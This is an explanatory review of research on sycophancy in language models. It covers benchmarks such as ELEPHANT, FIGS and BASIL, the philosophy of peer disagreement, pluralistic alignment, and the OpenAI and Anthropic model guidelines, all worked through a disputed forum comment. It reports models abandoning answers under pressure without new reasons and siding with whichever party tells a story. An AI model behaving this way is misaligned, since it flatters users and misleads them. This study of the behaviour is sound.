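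Atwell and colleagues tried two remedies. The first corrects the model's priors using known answers, then adjusts its posteriors to match. Doing both reduced the error, but correcting only the priors increased it. The second needs no answer key and fine-tunes the model on its own most consistent posteriors. They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, using supervised fine-tuning or DPO. When they asked once for each probability, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.41 with DPO.

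The larger reduction, from supervised fine-tuning, overstates the improvement because the shift toward a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model had mostly learned to treat a third person's opinion like the user's, rather than to give opinions less weight. When the researchers asked five times, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77 after supervised fine-tuning but fell to 0.34 after DPO.

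### The same dispute from both sides

A model's verdict on a quarrel should not depend on which party tells the story, provided both accounts contain the same facts. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this principle with 1,591 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole where readers had decided that the writer was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and eleven models judged both versions, answering only whether the writer was at fault.

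Cheng and colleagues give a model two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and count the pair as moral sycophancy if the model absolves both writers. In one pair, a daughter refuses to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". GPT-4o absolved whichever of them told the story, while Gemini absolved the daughter and blamed the mother in both versions. On average, the models absolved both writers in 48 percent of pairs, ranging from 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68 percent for Llama 3 8B.

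This test doesn't require knowing the correct verdict, because a model that consistently sided with the mother would also pass. But absolving both parties doesn't prove that a model follows the speaker, because a model that absolved 70 percent of writers at random would absolve both parties in 49 percent of pairs. The two-option format also excludes the verdict that nobody was at fault, which could be the most reasonable one in a close dispute.

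One of the paper's own experiments suggests that leniency matters. Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so the user was no longer a party to the dispute. The rate fell only from 40 to 35 percent in GPT-4o and from 68 to 64 percent in Llama 3 8B, and it rose from 67 to 68 percent in Llama 3.3 70B. If the models had mainly been siding with the user, the rates should have fallen much more.

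The two versions may also contain different reasons. In an example from *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), a teenager complains that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner, while the mother calls it a "much-needed night" with coworkers. A model could reasonably be more sympathetic to the mother's account, even if it gave no weight to who was speaking.

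The score rises when a model is told to be sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model absolved both parties in 19 percent of pairs of accounts when told to be objective, 25 percent in the baseline condition, 41 percent when told to be mildly sycophantic, and 63 percent when told to be strongly sycophantic. Some of the 19 percent may come from leniency or differences between the accounts.

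Where people use a model can matter as much as its instructions. Klem and Peters ran 1,000 of the pairs on newer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash absolved both parties in 82.3 percent of pairs through the developer interface, but in 43 percent through the public chat site. They also note that SycEval ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranked it as the least. Evidently, how often a model abandons factual answers doesn't reliably predict whether it sides with the person telling a story.

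### Judging the reason for a change

Pulipaka and colleagues' test, FIGS, examines the reason for a change of mind instead of its direction. A simulated user exchanges ten messages with the tested model, following a plan for when to apply pressure and when to introduce evidence. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, then scores the whole conversation from 1 (a pass) to 4 and lists any rules the tested model broke.

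Two of the ten rules separate justified from unjustified changes of position. In the paper's example, a manager suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model replies that the delay does not prove intent. The model should keep its position if the manager then says "I need you to take my side", but change it if the manager produces a verified message in which the colleague admits the delay was deliberate. Other rules cover acknowledging the user's feelings, so that a model can express sympathy without being marked as sycophantic.

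ELEPHANT's scores for individual replies do not distinguish justified conclusions from simple endorsement of the user. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote 50 pairs of equally warm replies, one justified and one simply endorsing the user. ELEPHANT's score for emotional validation flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the endorsing ones. The FIGS judge also flagged 48 of the endorsing replies, but none of the justified ones. This criticism does not apply to the paired disputes.

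Across eight recent models, the share of sycophancy conversations containing a failure ranged from 26.2 percent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The most common failure was giving way to pressure without new reasons, which happened in 33 percent of conversations on average. Telling the models to put accuracy first cut this to 5 percent, but they then more often ignored or misrepresented what users had said about their feelings and circumstances.

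No model broke the rule about updating on evidence, with or without those instructions. Current models may reliably accept good evidence, but the rule may also be too easy to satisfy, because a model that always agreed would pass when new evidence supports the user. Ma and colleagues found that training smaller models against yielding often made them less likely to correct mistakes, so the ability to update needs a harder test.

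Counting how often a model changes sides, as SYCON Bench does, is inadequate because some changes are justified. Pulipaka and colleagues applied this method to 55 of the conversations with justified updates. It recorded a change in 25, and the FIGS judge found nothing wrong in 14 of those.

FIGS still depends on someone's judgment about which reasons are good enough. Each scenario specifies the facts and where the user is right or wrong, which is close to an answer key. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge agreed with human scores at 0.63 on new conversations. Human raters agreed with one another at about 0.60 on an earlier set, so people also differ over when a model has been sycophantic.

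### When annotators split six to four

For the forum comment, each test can detect something different:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval with the majority label | Whether the answer moved toward or away from the majority | Whether the move was justified |
| BASIL | Extra weight for the user's opinion compared with a stranger's | Whether the model's starting view is reasonable |
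| Paired accounts, as in ELEPHANT | A verdict that changes with the speaker | Whether leniency or a difference in the accounts is responsible |
| FIGS | A change that follows pressure but no new reason | Whether a reason is good enough when people weigh it differently |

The most informative test would combine the last three tests and use comments with recorded votes. The tester would first ask the model whether a comment is offensive and what share of people it estimates would find it so. In separate copies of the conversation, the user would then call the comment offensive or harmless, or say that a stranger had called it that. Another copy would add a relevant fact, such as who wrote the comment. A copy with no opinion, like Huang and Zhang's matched control, would show how often the answer changes by chance. The wording, number of turns and formatting instructions would have to be the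 same in every copy.

The model can be given opposite user opinions about the same comment in two conversations. This avoids the problem of rewritten stories and provides a rough standard for how far the model should move. If the user counts as an eleventh annotator, a 60 percent estimate that the comment is offensive should fall to about 55 percent when the user calls it harmless and rise to about 64 percent when the user calls it offensive. A gap of about 9 points between the two conversations would therefore be reasonable. If the estimate fell to 40 percent when the user said "harmless", the model would have given that user the weight of five annotators.

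The verdict provides a coarser check. One more vote would not overturn the majority, so an unsupported opinion should not reverse the verdict. If the answer changes when the opinion comes from the user but not when it comes from the stranger, the model is probably following the user. If it changes in both cases, the model may give any opinion too much weight. A model that never changes its answer would do well on all these comparisons, so the test also needs the copy with the relevant fact. A new group of annotators could judge the comment with that fact included to establish which way the estimate should move.

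This approach doesn't show which verdict the model should give, or whether it should give one. ELEPHANT's existing pairs are also unsuitable for studying close disputes, because Cheng and colleagues kept only cases in which readers had chosen a clear side.

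## What should a model do when a user objects and no single answer is right?

When a user objects to an answer on a contested question, the best reply depends on why people disagree. A user who says "I don't think it is" about something the model labeled offensive might define the word differently, have different tastes or values, or know a fact the model lacks.

### What the user can settle

Kraus and Kroll sort labeling tasks by how much they depend on the annotator's own beliefs. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so if two annotators' counts differ, at least one is wrong. Annotators draw on their own experience to recognize sexist or political language, so they can reasonably disagree. Kraus and Kroll would correct differences in the counts but preserve differences in judgments about language, though they caution that subjective tasks also contain ordinary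 mistakes.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) make finer distinctions in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*. They collected about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers, and grouped them by the source of the disagreement, such as conflicting moral principles, personal taste, local customs or incomplete science. Where a data set recorded people's votes, they generally kept only questions on which neither answer had more than 70 percent, a limit the forum comment meets with its six-to-four split.

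If the request was unclear, the user can clarify it. Suppose the comment contains swearing that isn't directed at anyone, and the user counts a comment as offensive only if it insults someone. The model can adopt that definition and agree that the comment is not offensive. This changes the question rather than the model's judgment, and the model should say so, or the user may think the original answer was a mistake. Questions about customs are often unclear in the same way. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of whether it is proper to give gifts with both hands or only the right hand, which depends on the country.

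When the answer depends on what the user meant and the model can't guess it, the model should ask. If both answers fit in a sentence, it can give both. Current training may discourage asking, since the language-model judge in *Diverging Preferences* scored clarifying questions well below replies that covered several readings.

In matters of taste, the model should follow the user's preference. If someone likes the plainer of two drafts for a birthday card, the model should use that draft, though it needn't pretend to have liked it all along. But the preference only shows what this user wants. If the user asks whether the guests will enjoy anchovy ice cream, the answer depends on the guests, and the user's own fondness for it is only one opinion among many.

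A dispute about values is harder. People may understand a comment, know who wrote it and still disagree about whether it is offensive. Neither the user nor the model can settle that for everyone else. The model can describe how people disagree and why. If it has already given a judgment, it should keep it until the user offers a reason to change it, which could be an argument rather than a new fact. For example, a user might point out that the model called a nearly identical comment about another group harmless. That is a good reason to change one of the two judgments, but it doesn't show which one.

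Hard factual questions have right answers, even if nobody knows them yet. "Are there parallel universes?" is one of the unsolved questions in Radharapu and colleagues' collection. A poll would reveal little about the universe, so the model's confidence should depend on the evidence rather than on how opinion is split. A user who describes a relevant measurement gives the model evidence to weigh, but a simple "no" provides very little unless it comes from a cosmologist. Even then, the model would do better to ask for the reasoning.

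Real objections often combine several kinds of disagreement, as did many of the disagreements over the tweets that Sandri and colleagues studied. When a user objects without giving a reason, the model usually can't tell which kind it faces, so it should explain what its answer depends on. The user can then correct the definition, supply a missing fact or argue about the values.

### Counting the user as one more annotator

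If the question is what share of people would find the forum comment offensive, the user can again count as an eleventh annotator. A more careful version of that calculation begins with a uniform prior, which treats every share from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, and then adds the votes. The estimated share is

(votes for "offensive" + 1) / (all votes + 2)

If six of ten votes call a comment offensive, the estimated share of the public who would find it offensive is 7/12, or 58 percent. This is slightly below 60 percent because the prior has the same effect as one extra vote on each side. If the user calls the comment harmless, the estimate falls to 7/13, or 54 percent. The chance that more than half the public would find the comment offensive falls further, from 73 to 61 percent, so the model should still lean toward "offensive" but express less confidence that most people agree.

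As before, the effect depends on how many votes the model starts with:

| Votes for "offensive" | Estimate before the objection | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| None recorded | 50% | 33% |
| 6 of 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 59% |

This calculation assumes that the user resembles a randomly chosen annotator who saw what the others saw. It can be wrong when the user knows something the annotators didn't. Suppose the comment contains a slur, and only the user knows that its writer belongs to the group the slur refers to. If three of the six annotators who chose "offensive" would have changed their votes on learning this, the tally would be three out of ten and the estimate 33 percent. The fact would then move the estimate more than five times as far as another opinion would. The model can't verify the user's claim, but it can weight the claim by how likely it is to be true. If it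 assigns the claim a probability of 80 percent, the estimate should be about 38 percent.

A user who belongs to the affected group needs different treatment, because the model now has to estimate the opinions of both the general public and the group. The user still counts as one vote in the estimate for the public. The ten annotators may be a poor guide to the group's opinion if none of them belonged to it. If the model ignores their votes when estimating that opinion, a single member who calls the comment harmless lowers the estimated share of the group that finds it harmful from 50 to 33 percent. That is a large change, but the new estimate still implies that about a third of the group would disagree with the user.

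The model should give no weight to repetition. If the same user objects three times and the model adds a vote each time, its estimate falls to 7/15, or 47 percent, and one person has overturned the majority. The model can also double-count when a user reports an opinion that the recorded votes already include, for instance because the user was one of the original annotators.

Developers who train on conversations face a related problem, because people who agree with an answer rarely say so. Suppose 100 users see the verdict "offensive", 60 agree silently, and 20 of the other 40 object. Adding only the objections to the original votes would lower the estimated share who agree to 22 percent, while counting all 100 opinions would leave it at 60 percent.

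### Should equals move toward each other?

The calculation treats disagreement as evidence about what people think. Philosophers have debated whether disagreement is also evidence about who is right, mostly through cases in which two "epistemic peers", people who are equally likely to be correct, reach different conclusions.

David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News* (2007) includes a well-known example in which two friends split a restaurant bill and work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally good at this in the past, and neither has any special reason to doubt the other today. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident and consider the two answers about equally likely. He sees this as good news because other people's answers give us a chance to catch our own errors. He also argues that neither friend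 may dismiss the other merely by repeating the calculation that led to the dispute. If one of them had announced a share of $450, more than the whole bill, the other would have an independent reason to think something had gone wrong.

Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view, in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). He argues that when an adviser disagrees with you, your confidence in your answer should match the chance you would have given yourself beforehand of being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. If you would have thought you were both equally likely to be right, you should now be 50 percent confident in your answer. If you favored your own answer instead, you could conclude after many disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking who was right.

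Equal weight for equals does not mean splitting the difference with everyone. On a yes-or-no question, suppose the model is right with probability m and the user with probability u, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

m(1 − u) / [m(1 − u) + u(1 − m)]

Suppose a model that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with a user on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the probability that the model is right is 50 percent if the user is equally reliable, 86 percent if the user is right 60 percent of the time, and 32 percent if the user is right 95 percent of the time. On Elga's view, a model should therefore sometimes change its answer because a user disagrees, even if the user gives no reasons.

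Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference gives too little weight to the evidence the two people began with. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20 percent likely. One peer reads it correctly and says 20 percent, and the other misreads it and says 80. If both move to 50, they end up in the same place however well each of them reasoned. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly argues that the person who judged the evidence correctly may keep their view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) softens this view by treating a peer's disagreement as further evidence, to be weighed with the original evidence. The person who read the evidence correctly should then usually move somewhat, but less than the person who misread it. When many peers reach a conclusion independently, their agreement can outweigh one person's reading of the evidence.

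On Kelly's view, it matters why a language model gives one answer a much higher probability than the others. If the gap reflects good evidence, the model has grounds to hold firm. If it comes from memorizing a majority label, it reflects little more than a vote, and the model should have been less certain even before the user objected. But a model that has misread the evidence can give its answer just as high a probability as one that has read it correctly, so Kelly's standard seems more useful to researchers, who can examine the evidence afterward, than to a model deciding how to reply.

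Elga's rule has its own practical difficulty on moral questions, because it lets people discount those whose values differ most from their own. He considers two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related questions. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she has no reason to expect Beth to be as reliable as herself. Elga uses this example to answer the charge that his view would make people spineless by requiring them to give up their convictions whenever they met an intelligent opponent. But a model that applied the same reasoning could ignore exactly the users whose views its training data had underrepresented.

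A user and a model are rarely peers under Kelly's early definition, which requires them to be equally familiar with the evidence and equally capable of judging it. The model may have trained on more discussions of offensive language than anyone could read, while the user may know the forum, the writer and the joke behind the comment. Elga's definition requires only that they be equally likely to be right. Developers could estimate this for mathematics or medicine by comparing past answers with known correct ones. Disputes about values have no such answers to compare against, so nobody can say whether the user meets Elga's standard.

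Unlike a person meeting an opposing view for the first time, a model trained on many arguments from both sides gains little when a user restates one of them. Kelly notes in his 2005 paper that whether anyone actually holds a view can be a historical accident, while the arguments for it are the same either way. For the forum comment, the two positions therefore lead to nearly the same answer. Even if the model gives every peer equal weight, it has to count the ten annotators as well as the user, so the user's opinion should move it only slightly. The two positions give different answers when a model with a good argument faces one equally reliable person who disagrees and no other opinions are available.

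### Three ways to represent many views

Researchers in pluralistic alignment study how a single model can serve people whose values conflict. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton pluralist model presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from a perspective that the user chooses. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

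A reply that presents the range of views on the forum comment might explain that some people object to the slur in any setting, while others think it depends on the speaker. As with a reply that reports a share, the model then has little to retract when a user objects. The method's main weakness is false balance. "People disagree about this" is true of both a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split, and without the shares a user can't tell which it is. Somebody must also decide which views are reasonable enough to include. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a since-replaced version of the company's rules for its models, called for attention in proportion to a view's acceptance and its evidential support. These can conflict, since a popular view may have weak evidence.

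Presenting the range of opinion can also be a way to avoid answering. The model never risks being wrong, but a moderator who has to decide whether to delete the forum comment gets little help. The comment is a closer call than whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, a question in OpenAI's 2025 text to which a balanced reply was plainly a failure.

Models seem able to give balanced answers when the format allows them. Radharapu and colleagues found that five models were fairly neutral when answering disputed questions if they could call both sides debatable. Without that option, GPT-4o often picked a side. The models were also much more likely to take sides when they judged two opposing replies, even though they could declare a tie. Preference data from such judges could therefore teach other models to take sides.

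A model can avoid judging whose values are right by answering from the perspective the user chooses. A novelist, for example, can ask how a strict moderator would react to a comment, then how a regular on the forum would. But a steerable model becomes sycophantic if it treats every objection as a request to change perspective, because it then agrees with each user in turn. The perspective also needs a definition. If a user asks for the view of "young women" or "conservatives", the model may produce a stereotype. Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details predict how a person labels text much less well than that person's own past labels do.

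Someone other than the user may also choose the perspective a model argues from. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed a developer to have the model argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know the developer had done so. In that case, a model that holds firm when the user objects could be defending the developer's opinion.

Matching a population works well for estimating survey results but poorly for a single conversation. If the model called the forum comment offensive in six conversations out of ten, it would match the annotators, but each user would get a blunt verdict chosen by chance. Reporting the share of annotators who found the comment offensive avoids this. A more serious problem with both approaches is that a population can be prejudiced, and something is not acceptable just because most people think it is. The result also depends on which population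 is chosen. The forum's regulars, the public and the group that the slur refers to may each split differently, and Kraus and Kroll treat whom to ask as one of the basic questions for any subjective task.

The three proposals suit different cases. When a request is unclear or a matter of taste, following the user's perspective is usually right. When the dispute is about values, giving the range of views is more useful if the model also estimates what share of people hold each one, which is a factual question. None of the three proposals settles whether the model should add its own judgment.

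### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganized on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five central values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

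OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps a strong default of approaching questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. This distinction addresses the main risk of a steerable model. A user who writes "Judge this by my forum's rules" is requesting a perspective, while one who writes "I don't think it is" is only objecting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, connects the rule to growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

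Two months earlier, in August, OpenAI had also updated its guidance to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). This matters when a user's objection rests on a mistaken claim.

The October 2025 version went into more detail about contested topics. On ethical questions such as euthanasia, the model was generally supposed to describe laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance, but it was supposed to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It was also supposed to be a "firm sounding board" that could disagree respectfully and wouldn't change its stance just to agree with someone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found them similar in substance. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.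 This is a serious gap for contested questions, because a model needs the most guidance where the vote is close.

In one example from the 2025 text, a user presses the model to pick a side in a debate, and in the approved reply the model flips an imaginary coin and gets "yes". The user gets a verdict that is clearly not a considered judgment. In another example, a user argues that the model should write sexual content, and OpenAI marks it as a violation when the model replies that the user has made a good case and drops the rule. A good argument may change what a model says about a question, but it does not entitle the user to change the model's instructions.

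The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's rules do, and Mowshowitz thinks this difference has grown. On contested political and moral topics, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer opinions. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. OpenAI's 2025 text instead approved a reply to a question about affirmative action in which the model said it had no opinion. Both companies reject false balance where the answer is clear, and Anthropic also considers it dishonest to be deliberately vague to avoid controversy.

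Anthropic presents honesty toward users as a form of care. In Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, says that telling a person something "that's hard to hear" can be a way to care for them, as long as the model isn't harsh about it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks it to approach moral questions as humbly as open factual ones, and to revise its principles and intuitions in light of each other. A user's argument therefore has more room to change Claude's moral judgment than it would if Claude took no stance by default. The exceptions are a few absolute limits, such as the ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, where Claude can call an argument interesting and still refuse.

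The companies explain their caution differently. OpenAI says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It is similarly cautious about individuals in the new Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wants the model to raise information or consequences a user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. Anthropic places more trust in the model's own moral judgment, but asks the model to be reserved about expressing that judgment to people who disagree.

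Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate synthetic training data. A Claude model's tendency to keep or drop an answer could therefore come partly from examples based on the constitution, as well as from annotators' labels. Both companies admit that their models don't fully follow their published rules yet, so neither document is evidence of how a model behaves when a user objects.

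### Possible replies about the forum comment

Suppose the forum comment contains a slur, and the model has told a user, "I'd call it offensive, but it's a close call. Six out of ten people who rated it found it offensive."

Suppose the user asks, "Are you sure?" A reasonable reply would be, "I'm not sure everyone would agree, since four of the ten raters didn't. I still lean toward offensive because of the slur. Is there something about the context I should know?" The user has not openly given an opposing opinion, so the model keeps both its judgment and its estimate of the share of people who would call the text offensive. If the user adds, "I don't think it is," that estimate should fall by about four points, which is too small a change to be worth mentioning.

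Kelly's approach would support keeping the judgment if the slur is a good reason for it. Elga's would require the model to move further toward the user's view if the user were known to judge such comments as reliably as the model and nobody else had voted. An Overton pluralist, or a model under OpenAI's 2025 default for moral questions, would probably have left out "I still lean toward offensive" and explained both sides. Anthropic's rules would allow Claude to withhold its view, but not to pretend it had none.

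Next, the user explains that the writer belongs to the group the slur refers to, and that people on the forum use the word about themselves. The model might reply, "That changes my answer. The raters didn't know who wrote it. If people there use the word that way, I wouldn't call the comment offensive, though some members of the group may dislike the word whoever uses it." Elga, Christensen and Kelly could all accept this, because the user has supplied evidence, not just an opinion. They could still disagree about how much one unverified statement should change the model's answer. People who object to the slur in any setting would not change their verdict, and the reply has to acknowledge their view.

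Suppose the user offers no new facts but says, "On my forum, I only want to remove comments that attack a particular person." The model might reply, "Under that rule the comment can stay, because it doesn't attack anyone in particular. Some of your readers will probably still find it offensive." The user is entitled to set the standard for their own forum, so the model should apply it without claiming to have changed its verdict on the comment. If the user had said only "I'd prefer you to call it harmless", the model would have no reason to change that verdict, though it could offer to write the case for the user's view.

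The steerable approach fits this last reply best, but the rule also affects the forum's other members, who did not choose it. Someone who cares most about those members' interests would want the model to point out who might be hurt, perhaps before it applies the rule. The single sentence about other readers would be enough for someone who cares most about the user's freedom to run the forum.
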